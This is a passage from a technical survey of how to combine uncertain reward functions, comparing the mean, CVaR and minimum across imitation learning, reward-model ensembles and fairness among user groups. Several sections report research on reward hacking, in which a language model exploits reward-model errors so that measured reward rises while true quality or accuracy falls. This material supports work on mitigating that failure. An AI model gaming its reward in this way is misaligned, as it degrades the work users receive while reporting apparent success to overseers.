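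### Learning from demonstrations

Brown and colleagues developed their mixture of the mean and CVaR for imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from a person's demonstrations without being given a reward function. Many reward functions usually explain the same demonstrations. Earlier methods trained either for the average or most probable of these functions or for the worst one, but neither approach suits every task. A self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, while a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern faces little risk.

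The guesses come from *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the demonstrator usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. It gives higher probability to reward functions that better explain the observed actions, and a sampling algorithm draws reward functions according to these probabilities. Brown and colleagues used 2,000 sampled reward functions in each of two experiments, weighted them equally, and found the best policy with the linear programme described earlier.

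Their first experiment had no demonstrations, so they drew the reward functions from assumed distributions of costs. At each of four stages in a machine's ageing, a factory must decide whether to replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but may be very expensive, especially for an old machine. The tail share was 0.01, so CVaR averaged the 20 worst scores out of 2,000.

With all the weight on the mean, the best policy never replaces anything. As weight moves to CVaR, the policy starts replacing parts some of the time. Under pure CVaR, it replaces them with some probability at the second and third stages and always at the fourth. Replacement may also turn out to be expensive, so choosing randomly between replacing and not replacing reduces the exposure to either cost. CVaR improved greatly with only a small loss in expected return.

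In the second experiment, the learner had to leave a grid of white and red cells, each with an unknown cost. Its one demonstration stayed on white cells and never entered the top right of the grid, from which the shortest way out crosses red cells. The best policy under the mean took this shortcut, while the route under pure CVaR with a tail share of 0.05 depended on what the researchers measured.

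### Scores or gains over the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues applied CVaR either to a policy's scores or to its gains over the demonstrator, where a gain is the policy's score minus the demonstrator's under the same guess. The CVaR policy avoided every red cell when it used gains, but took a shortcut through one red cell at the far right when it used scores.

An invented example shows why. The penalty for crossing a cell is 1 for white and 8 for red under one guess, and 4 for white and 5 for red under the other. The shortcut crosses one cell of each colour, the detour crosses four white cells, and the demonstrator crossed three white cells.

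| Route and measure | Red much worse | Every cell expensive | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, score | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Detour, score | −4 | −16 | −16 |
| Shortcut, gain | −6 | 3 | −6 |
| Detour, gain | −1 | −4 | −4 |

The minimum selects the shortcut when applied to scores and the detour when applied to gains. If every cell carries a large penalty, the detour and the demonstrator's route both score very low, so subtracting the demonstrator's score from the detour's removes most of the loss. The shortcut's mean is one point higher than the detour's for both scores and gains, because subtracting the demonstrator's score shifts both means equally.

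Measuring gains over the demonstrator makes sense when the demonstrator is competent and the main worry is that the policy will do worse than that person. It is less suitable when the demonstrations are poor, because a policy can then beat the demonstrator under every guessed reward function and still do badly.

Both versions did better than two earlier methods, one of them based on the worst case, whose policies moved partly at random. The comparison used the same 2,000 guesses that the new policies were trained on, so it shows that the optimisation worked but not that the guesses included the true reward function. The researchers also rescaled each reward function so that its vector of feature weights had length 1, which gives the guesses a common unit, but only by convention.

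### Tests on larger tasks

Javed and colleagues used their policy gradient to train the same mixture on tasks with unknown dynamics. In one, a cart balances a pole and receives a reward of $b$ times its position, where $b$ is one of seven evenly spaced values from −1 to 0.2. One unit to the left of centre, the reward averages 0.4 over the guesses, but the lowest is −0.2. At the centre, the reward is 0 under every guess. The three lowest rewards on the left, −0.2, 0 and 0.2, average zero, so CVaR favours the centre for any tail share below 3/7. In training, more weight on CVaR lowered the expected return and raised the CVaR.

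In a navigation task, a patch of uncertain ground lay near the route to the goal. Crossing it was favourable on average but had a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. Policies trained mostly on the mean crossed the patch, while those trained mostly on CVaR went around it.

The more informative tests started from a few comparisons between demonstrations. One robot had to collect trash in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. A robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The table compares training on the mean of the guesses with training on the mixture.

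| Test | Result per episode | Mean | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash robot | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Trash robot | Steps in the grey area | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm | Steps in the unknown region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The trash robot learned from only three comparisons, in which the better demonstrations also spent more time in the white area. The average reward function therefore gave about as much weight to being in the white area as to picking up trash, so the robot could earn reward without collecting much. Many individual guesses gave the white area a negative weight, and a policy could do well under those only by collecting trash. For the arm, the guessed rewards for the unknown region ranged from very good to very bad but were slightly positive on average, so maximizing the mean favored entering it.

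In a boxing video game, the mixture scored 23.9 and the best other method 1.7. These differences are large, but the researchers report results at the best mixing weight for the trash robot and the boxing game, while training on the mean had no such setting to tune. The reported weight on the mean was 0.8 for the trash robot, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for boxing, so it is hard to tell from these results which weight to choose for a new task. The arm's results varied widely between episodes, and the mixture's small advantage at the target could be chance.

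### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model for a language model is also a guess, in this case about which answers people prefer. If developers train a language model hard enough against one reward model, it starts to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. The measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls, a problem known as *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*. A common defence is an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained reward models whose scores developers combine.

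In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to measure true quality, and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its judgments, varying only the random seed. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

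The first experiments used *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With flipped labels and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, using the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. All three rules beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

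With flipped labels, the ensemble's variance, which measures how much its reward models disagree, grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Under the mean, the language model was evidently moving towards answers that some reward models overrated and others did not. The variance penalty discourages this, but it isn't monotone, so it can rank an answer lower when one reward model scores it higher.

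Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. On a summarisation task, best-of-n with the mean of five reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting model 90% of the time. It won 87.3% of the time when the five shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

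In these experiments, the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse, though cautious rules did slightly better when smaller reward models scored summaries. The two studies' results may differ because Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 answers rather than 12,500, which gave a single bad reward model fewer chances to distort the choice. Their labels also had none of the artificial noise that hurt the mean most.

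Coste and colleagues take the lowest reward separately for each answer, so they merge the reward models before averaging over answers. As in the earlier coin example, the merged average can be lower than the average under any single reward model, which is too pessimistic if one of the models is right about everything. Taking the minimum for each answer is reasonable if every model makes mistakes on some answers, which is more realistic for an ensemble.

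### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. They replace the single reward for an answer with a probability distribution $p$ over its possible rewards $r$. An imaginary adversary may change $p$ to another distribution $q$, at a cost of $\tau$ times the *KL divergence* from $p$ to $q$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The adversary's best choice gives

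$$\min_q\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\} = -\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right].$$

To see this, let $q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p\,e^{-r/\tau}$. If we expand the KL divergence, the quantity in braces equals the right-hand side plus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. This last term is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise.

The result is the soft minimum from the section on coherence. It approaches the mean as $\tau$ grows and the minimum as $\tau$ goes to zero. If the rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$.

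The last rule can fail badly for other distributions. If eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| $\tau$ | Soft minimum | Mean minus variance$/(2\tau)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\tau = 0.25$, the variance penalty gives a value below the lowest of the ten reward models' scores, and no weighted average of those scores could be that low.

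Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\tau$ as in the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, so that developers have one fewer number to tune. They acknowledge that the two could differ, and there is no strong reason for them to match, since one reflects how far the model may move and the other how unreliable the reward models are. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five reward models, the typical error is about 71% of the true value.

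CVaR instead limits the adversary by capping the weight each reward model can receive. Hahami and colleagues recommend it when extreme rewards are common, because a single very low reward can dominate the exponential in the soft minimum. In the example, CVaR with a tail share of one half is 0.4. Every cautious rule still depends on disagreement between the reward models being a good guide to error. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing estimates of reward-model uncertainty separately from training, describes the theory behind this uncertainty as under-explored.

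### The Bayesian case for the mean

If guess $i$ has probability $p_i$, a policy's expected true score is $\sum p_i J_i$. A learner that maximises anything else may end up with a lower expected score, so a Bayesian who trusts the probabilities should maximise the mean. This also applies when mistakes are dangerous. If a broken machine would bankrupt the factory, the reward functions should already give that outcome an enormous penalty, and adding CVaR could count the danger twice.

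A learner that maximises the mean can still behave cautiously if it can find out more about which guess is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume a learner that maximises expected reward over time, which gives it reasons to ask questions and keep its options open. They measure the loss of options by how much an action reduces the return achievable afterwards under each guess, compared with doing nothing, and average this over the guesses. For example, a household robot can bake a cake without knowing what colour its owner wants the walls, but it should find out before painting them.

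The main objection to the Bayesian argument is that the probabilities may be wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain how this happens when two sources of evidence conflict because the learner has misunderstood at least one of them. Suppose one source gives the value of an hour of Alice's time as 1 dollar and another gives it as 9 dollars, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 dollar. Combining them by Bayes' rule gives 5 dollars with a standard deviation of only 0.71. The learner becomes more confident, although 5 dollars is extremely unlikely given either source alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the learner to keep considering a wide range of reward functions.

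CVaR can allow for prior probabilities that are too low. With prior weights $p_i$ and tail share $\alpha$, the least favourable weighting can give guess $i$ at most $p_i/\alpha$, so a tail share of 0.1 protects against probabilities that are up to ten times too low. Designers can therefore choose the tail share based on how far off they think their probabilities might be. But CVaR can't help if the true reward function has a probability of zero because nobody included it among the guesses.

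Optimisation makes wrong probabilities more harmful, because it favours policies whose scores are mistakenly high. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for training with a KL penalty. There, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a number proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\tau$ is the size of the penalty. If a reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the error multiplies that answer's odds relative to a correctly rated answer by 2.7 at $\tau = 1$ and by 148 at $\tau = 0.2$.

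They also prove that averaging helps if the reward models are independent and right on average. As the number of models $n$ grows, the gap in true reward between the resulting policy and one trained on the true reward function shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The guarantee can be very weak in practice, because the constant in their bound may grow exponentially as the penalty gets smaller. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\tau = 0.2$, the constant can be about 110,000. If the reward models share a bias, averaging more of them produces the policy that is best for the biased reward function.

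The mean is therefore a good choice when the probabilities are well founded or when the learner can check with its user before doing anything irreversible. The case for CVaR is stronger when there is little evidence and heavy optimisation, as in the experiments with three comparisons or 12,500 answers per prompt.

### Errors that every guess shares

No coherent operator can correct a mistake that all the guesses share. If every guess overrates a policy by $h$ points, the shift axiom gives

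$$\rho(x_1 + h, \dots, x_n + h) = \rho(x) + h,$$

so the policy's rating is also $h$ points too high under the mean, CVaR and the minimum. If the errors differ but all are at least $h$, monotonicity means the rating is too high by at least $h$. Subtracting the variance doesn't help with a common error either, because adding the same number to every score leaves the variance unchanged.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in trained language models that combining reward models didn't prevent. Models trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the source, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Combining the reward models didn't help because they all scored these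 features similarly. The researchers suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction once answers moved far from the training data.

Using models from different developers may not be enough to keep the average reward in line with accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model to solve school mathematics problems, using the average judgment of four models from different families as the reward. One of the four was the model in training. Accuracy first improved and then fell, while the average reward kept rising.

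Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can achieve. Suppose $n$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $c$ between pairs. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2(1-c)\,\frac{n-1}{n},$$

where disagreement is the variance of the scores for one answer, after removing any constant differences between the models. Adding models can't reduce the variance of the average error below $\sigma^2 c$. With a correlation of one half, even an unlimited number of reward models is only as good as two independent ones. In one of their tests, four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5.

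As the reward models' errors become more correlated, their average error varies more but the models disagree less. An ensemble can therefore agree closely because its members are accurate or because they make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases can't be told apart from the scores alone. If an answer's true reward were 2 points lower and every reward model overrated it by 2 points more, all the scores would stay the same.

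They also compared ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct 10% of the time under the mean and 10.8% under both the minimum and a penalty for uncertainty, a difference well within the margin of error. This would be expected if the reward models shared most of their errors, but the test could have missed real differences because only 3% of the language model's answers were correct.

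Detecting errors that the reward functions share requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check. Another reward model can serve as a check only if its errors are unrelated to theirs. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide on the open-ended prompts.

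A penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the damage from shared errors, because a larger $\tau$ reduces the advantage that any overrated answer gains. The penalty restricts real improvements in the same way, so developers still need outside evidence to set its strength.

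## When the reward functions are the interests of different people

When each reward function represents a different person, choosing an operator means deciding whose gains can offset whose losses. In economics, a *welfare function* is a rule that turns everyone's welfare into a single number. The mean is the utilitarian welfare function, because it ranks policies by total welfare. The minimum is the *maximin* rule, which the philosopher John Rawls defended for the basic institutions of society. CVaR is the average welfare of the worst-off share of the population. All three make sense only if the scores are comparable between people.

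### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a few modest-looking premises leave room only for a weighted sum:

- Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, and the person's score measures that utility.
- Society also ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent between them too.

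The premise about shared indifference makes a policy's social value a function $\rho$ of its score vector. A coin toss between two policies gives each person the average of the two scores. Since society also follows expected utility theory, the toss must be worth the average of the two policies' social values. For score vectors $x$ and $y$ and a coin of any bias $\lambda$,

$$\rho(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)y) = \lambda\rho(x) + (1-\lambda)\rho(y).$$

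The only functions with this property are weighted sums plus a constant. If a Pareto improvement must always raise the rating, the weights can all be positive. If swapping two people's scores must not change the rating, the weights are equal and the result is the mean.

The argument is powerful because adding up welfare is not among its premises. The conclusion is also less harsh on the poor than it may seem. If a meal raises a hungry person's score more than a well-fed person's, maximising the mean already requires giving the meal to the hungry person.

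Harsanyi gave a second argument for the mean. If you choose a policy without knowing which of the $n$ people you will be, and you are equally likely to be any of them, your expected score is the mean of their scores.

### The maximin reply

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also has people choose from behind a veil of ignorance, but he gives them no probabilities of ending up in each position. They can't calculate an expected score, so they compare arrangements by the worst position each allows. Rawls thought this reasonable because the worst position might be intolerable, while gains above a decent guaranteed minimum would matter much less. A learner that maximises the lowest score uses a rule of the same form, but Rawls was writing about the design of a society and goods such as income and opportunity, so his reasons may not apply to a chatbot's choice of tone.

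Harsanyi answered that someone who followed maximin in daily life could never cross a street, since the worst outcome of crossing is death. Defenders of maximin can reply that a person who crosses a street accepts a risk for their own benefit, whereas a policy may impose a loss on one person for the benefit of others.

One can also argue against the weighted sum without a veil of ignorance, by denying that society must follow expected utility theory. Diamond's coin toss over an indivisible good, discussed earlier, was an objection to this premise. Among coherent operators, only those with a single weighting in their weight set are consistent with expected utility theory.

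### CVaR between the two

CVaR satisfies the premise about shared indifference because it depends only on the scores. It departs from Harsanyi's formula only when two policies leave different people in the tail. If the same people are worst off under both policies, the CVaR of a coin toss between the policies is the average of their CVaRs. CVaR is therefore utilitarian within a fixed tail, where a one-point gain for one person offsets a one-point loss for another.

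Behind the veil of ignorance, CVaR with tail share $\alpha$ is the lowest expected score you could have if your chance of being any particular person may be up to $1/\alpha$ times the equal chance. With 1,000 people and a tail share of 0.1, for example, your chance of being any one of them could be as high as 1%. Harsanyi's chooser trusts the equal chances completely, which corresponds to a tail share of 1. Rawls's chooser has no probabilities at all, so every weighting is possible.

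The two views disagree most sharply about a large loss to one person that pays for small gains to many. Suppose $n$ people all have the same score, and a change takes $L$ points from one and gives $g$ points to each of the others. With $m = \alpha n$ people in the tail, and $m$ at least 1, the change raises CVaR if

$$(m-1)\,g > L.$$

The mean has the same condition with $n$ in place of $m$, and the minimum never allows the change. If one person in a million loses 10 points and everyone else gains 0.001, the total gain is about 1,000 points, so the mean rises. CVaR also rises at a tail share of 0.1, and falls only if the tail share is 0.01 or less. Among a hundred million people, it falls only if the tail share is about 0.0001 or less. Under a fixed tail share, small gains to enough people can therefore outweigh any loss to one person. CVaR protects a badly served share of the population,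 so a designer who wants to protect every individual needs the minimum or a separate limit on individual losses.

CVaR can also leave out a large loss. Suppose ten people out of a hundred score 2 and the other ninety score 9. A change takes 6 points from one of the ninety, who falls to 3, and gives 0.01 to each of the ten. At a tail share of 0.1, CVaR rises from 2 to 2.01, although the group loses 5.9 points in total. A utilitarian would find this absurd, and so would many people who care about equality. Mixing in the mean helps if its share is large enough. The change still raises the combined score with 10% of the weight on the mean, but lowers it with 15%.

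### Mandal and Gan's four axioms

Instead of arguing from a veil of ignorance, *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, by Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan, states what a fair ranking of policies should look like and asks which welfare functions comply. It has four axioms:

- Pareto: a Pareto improvement must strictly raise a policy's rating.
- Ratios: only the ratios between people's scores under two policies may affect how the two rank.
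- Anonymity: exchanging the reward functions among the people changes nothing.
- Continuity: if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two, made by averaging their occupancy measures, has the same rating as the policy in between.

Mandal and Gan prove that if every state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare, the product of the scores, satisfies all four axioms, up to transformations that preserve the ranking. The minimum fails the Pareto and ratio axioms. Generalised Gini welfare, the rank-weighted average whose weights never rise with rank, fails only the ratio axiom if all its weights are positive.

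In their counterexample, two people receive scores per step of (0.5, 0.5) under the first policy and (0.75, 0.375) under the second, so the first policy has the higher minimum. Multiplying the second person's rewards by 4 changes the scores to (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5), and the second policy then has the higher minimum. The ratio of each person's scores under the two policies does not change. Gini weights of 3/4 and 1/4 produce the same reversal.

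The paper's example does not work for Gini weights of exactly 2/3 and 1/3, because the rescaling does not reverse the ranking of the two policies. The theorem still holds for these weights, since they rank (2, 2) above (1, 3.5) but (2, 20) below (1, 35).

This result depends mainly on the ratio axiom, which in effect rules out comparing the units of different people's scores. A designer whose scores are comparable therefore has little reason to accept the axiom. Someone who doubts that the scores are comparable has a good reason to use Nash welfare, although Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each person.

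CVaR is a Gini rule whose weights are equal within the tail and zero outside it. If the tail share is at most $1 - 1/n$, the best-off person has zero weight, so CVaR violates the Pareto axiom and fails the same two axioms as the minimum. If the tail share is larger, everyone has some weight and CVaR satisfies the Pareto axiom.

Maximizing Nash welfare can leave the worst-off person with much less than maximizing the minimum does. Mandal and Gan prove that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each person at least $1/n$ of what they get under the maximin policy, and that no better guarantee is possible. Suppose one action gives ten people 0.01 each, while another gives nine of them 1 and the tenth almost nothing. The maximin policy always takes the first action. The policy with the highest Nash welfare takes the second action about 90% of the time, which gives the nine about 0.9 each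 and the tenth 0.001.

### What it costs to learn a fair policy

Mandal and Gan also ask how much welfare a learner loses while it is learning how its environment works. The learner goes through $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each reward is between 0 and 1. Its regret is the gap between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of the policy it used, summed over all episodes. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The CVaR entries follow from the results for Gini welfare, whose bounds allow zero weights.

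| Welfare function | Axioms it fails | Regret at most | Regret at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | none | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Gini, all weights positive | ratios | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Minimum | Pareto, ratios | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| CVaR, tail share up to $1 - 1/n$ | Pareto, ratios | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |

The algorithm behind the upper bounds keeps a range of plausible models of the environment and plans with the one that predicts the most welfare. If a model's error in each score is at most $d$, the error in the minimum, CVaR or Gini value is also at most $d$, however many people there are. If welfare is instead the product of the scores, an error in one score is multiplied by all the other scores, each of which can be as large as $H$.

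The upper bound for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of people because the product of $n$ scores can be as large as $H^n$. With 5 people and 10 steps, the product can reach 100,000. As a fraction of $H^n$, the upper bound is $nHS\sqrt{AT}$, which grows only in proportion to the number of people.

The problem with Gini welfare is computational. Mandal and Gan's planning step uses one constraint for every ordering of the $n$ people, and its running time grows faster than exponentially with $n$. Writing the Gini rule as a mixture of CVaRs, as in the section on coherence, would reduce the $n!$ constraints to about $n^2$.

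### Gini welfare in deep reinforcement learning

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards*, applied Gini welfare to environments that need neural networks. They require all weights to be positive and strictly decreasing, so a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one always raises the rating, provided it doesn't reverse their positions. CVaR lacks this property. At a tail share of 0.4, policy C from the five-stakeholder example, with scores of 9, 9, 8, 8 and 4, has a CVaR of 6. Moving a point from one of the stakeholders at 8 to the one at 4 leaves the CVaR at 6, because the two lowest scores are then 5 and 7. Moving half a point from a 9 to an 8 also leaves it at 6, because the other 8 is still in the tail.

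They adapted three standard algorithms. The adapted versions of A2C and PPO, which are policy gradient methods, estimate each person's score, sort the scores, and use the Gini weights to combine the individual gradients. DQN learns the value of each action, and its adapted version learns a separate value for each person and picks the action with the highest Gini value. This combines the values across people before averaging over chance events, so the algorithm maximises a lower bound on the intended objective.

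The tests covered two interacting species (sea otters and the abalone they eat), four roads at a traffic junction and sixteen computers sharing a network. The adapted algorithms achieved higher Gini welfare and less inequality than the originals on all three. Their average was lower on the species and traffic tasks, though the loss at the junction was limited. The best algorithm varied by task, with the adapted DQN doing well on the species task and the adapted PPO performing best at the junction.

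Each weight in these experiments was half the one before. With sixteen computers, the worst-served gets half the total weight, the four worst-served together get 94%, and the best-served gets about 0.0015%. Such a rule satisfies the Pareto axiom, but in practice it gives the best-off about as little weight as CVaR does.

Siddique and colleagues also show that a policy can be optimal from the starting state but not from a state it reaches later, the same problem that arose with replanning after a coin toss. If the learner instead maximises long-run average rewards, and can move between any two states that it can keep returning to, some policy is optimal from every state.

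### Training language models for the worst-served group

Developers usually train a language model on the pooled choices of all annotators, which lets a large group outvote a small one. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound on how much worse a group does under the policy trained on pooled choices than under the best policy for that group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks.

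If two groups want incompatible answers, any single policy falls short of at least one group's ideal, including a policy that maximises the lowest score. The theorem proves only that pooling shifts more of this shortfall onto small and unusual groups, which is less than they suggest by calling it an impossibility result.

Their alternative first sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each reward model to its annotators. It then trains one policy with PPO, and in each round uses only the reward model of the group with the lowest score.

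In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on their pooled choices produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case for the minimum, because a single review can satisfy both groups.

Larger tests used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% and 42%, so the model did worse than guessing for the minority. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging first by group A's preferences and then by group B's. In the 10:1 column,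 group B is the minority.

| Pair of groups | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Second | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Third | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Max-min training scores best for every group in the table. But Chakraborty and colleagues apparently trained it on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 column, where most of the differences are 3 points or less. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The evidence that pooled training fails minorities is stronger than the evidence from these win rates that max-min training fixes the problem. *MPO* (2025) also points to practical limitations of max-min training and proposes combining preferences by post-processing instead.

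### When the model knows the group

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces reward models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. The method computes the DPO loss for each group and applies the game over weights described earlier to these losses.

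They also put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can give Nigerian and Japanese users different answers and serve one group without disappointing the other. The groups compete only for the model's limited capacity to learn. This explains why applying the worst case to the reward-maximisation step, with an ordinary reward model, adds no protection. When each group has its own prompts, an unrestricted policy can give every group its best answers, and that policy also maximises the lowest score.

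In the main experiment, they trained the small model Gemma-2B to predict survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. On average over five runs, their method lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy compared with an ordinary method that minimises the average loss. It did this by giving more weight to the two groups that the starting model had predicted worst. In simulations where the groups differed in size and in how hard their preferences were to learn, it also beat a simpler method that corrects only for group size.

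A group's loss measures how badly the model predicts the group's choices, not the group's welfare. It can be high because the group's members disagree with each other. Training on the worst loss would then focus on a group whose choices are hard to predict, whether or not the model serves it badly. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case training often lowers average performance and has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. For less extreme cases, they offer a setting that trades off worst-case performance against average performance.

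### Adaptive weights

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) look for a way to combine rewards that lies between the mean and the minimum and needs no fixed tail share. Their method keeps each group's data private. A central server generates answers, each group scores them with its own preference predictor, and the server merges the scores into one reward.

The weights depend on a running average $h_g$ of each group's past rewards:

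$$a_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}.$$

A group whose average reward is 0.1 below another's gets 2.7 times the other group's weight, and one that is 0.02 below gets 1.2 times. These weights equal the derivatives of the soft minimum with $\gamma = 10$ with respect to the groups' average rewards. The server multiplies each group's reward by $a_g$ and puts the results through another formula, which gives nearly a weighted average for such small numbers. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, the server uses the plain mean instead.

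Srewa and colleagues tested the method on two collections of survey questions, one with countries as groups and the other with American demographic groups. In one task, the model had to rank the possible answers as each group would. The table gives the average score across groups, then the lowest group score.

| Survey and model | Mean | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
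| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The paper's main reported result is that the adaptive method improves the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging, which matches the first row (0.461 against 0.359). However, the original Gemma model scored 0.434 for its worst-served group. Averaging lowered that score, and the adaptive method raised it by only 6%.

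The table is also puzzling because a learner that successfully maximised the mean would have the highest average in every row, but training on the mean achieved this in only one row out of six. Training on the minimum produced the highest minimum in only two. The adaptive weights seem to have made training work better, which is useful, but the comparison is then weak evidence about which welfare function gives the best trade-off. The scores also have no error ranges, and the same predictors supplied both the training rewards and the test targets. In a second task, where the model predicted the full distribution of answers, the adaptive method did best on most measures, but Qwen3-0.6B had a higher average on the American survey when trained on the minimum (0.823 against 0.780).

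### Choosing answers that raters agree on

A developer can also take disagreement into account after training. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates several answers to a prompt and selects the one with the highest soft minimum over raters' scores. A variant considers only the answers whose soft minimum is within a small margin of the highest, and selects the one whose scores have the smallest standard deviation across raters.

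They tested this on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, using separate groups of raters to choose the answers and to judge them. The table compares the variant with choosing the answer that has the highest average.

| Prompts | Rule | Mean rating | Spread between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest average | 7.56 | 0.67 |
| All | Variant | 8.08 | 0.55 |
| Most disputed fifth | Highest average | 7.62 | 1.00 |
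| Most disputed fifth | Variant | 8.34 | 0.65 |

If the averages were exact, no rule could achieve a higher mean rating than choosing the answer with the highest average, so the improvement in the mean probably comes from noise in the averages. When a few raters are split over an answer, their average poorly predicts what other raters will think, which is one reason Zou and colleagues give for penalising spread. The experiment is stronger evidence for caution about noisy ratings than for the method's fairness to a minority.

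They also report that CVaR with a tail share of 10% rose from 6.73 to 7.62. This CVaR averages over the worst tenth of prompts, so it does not show how the worst-served tenth of people fared. Because the method treats each prompt separately, it can't detect whether the same people lose every time.

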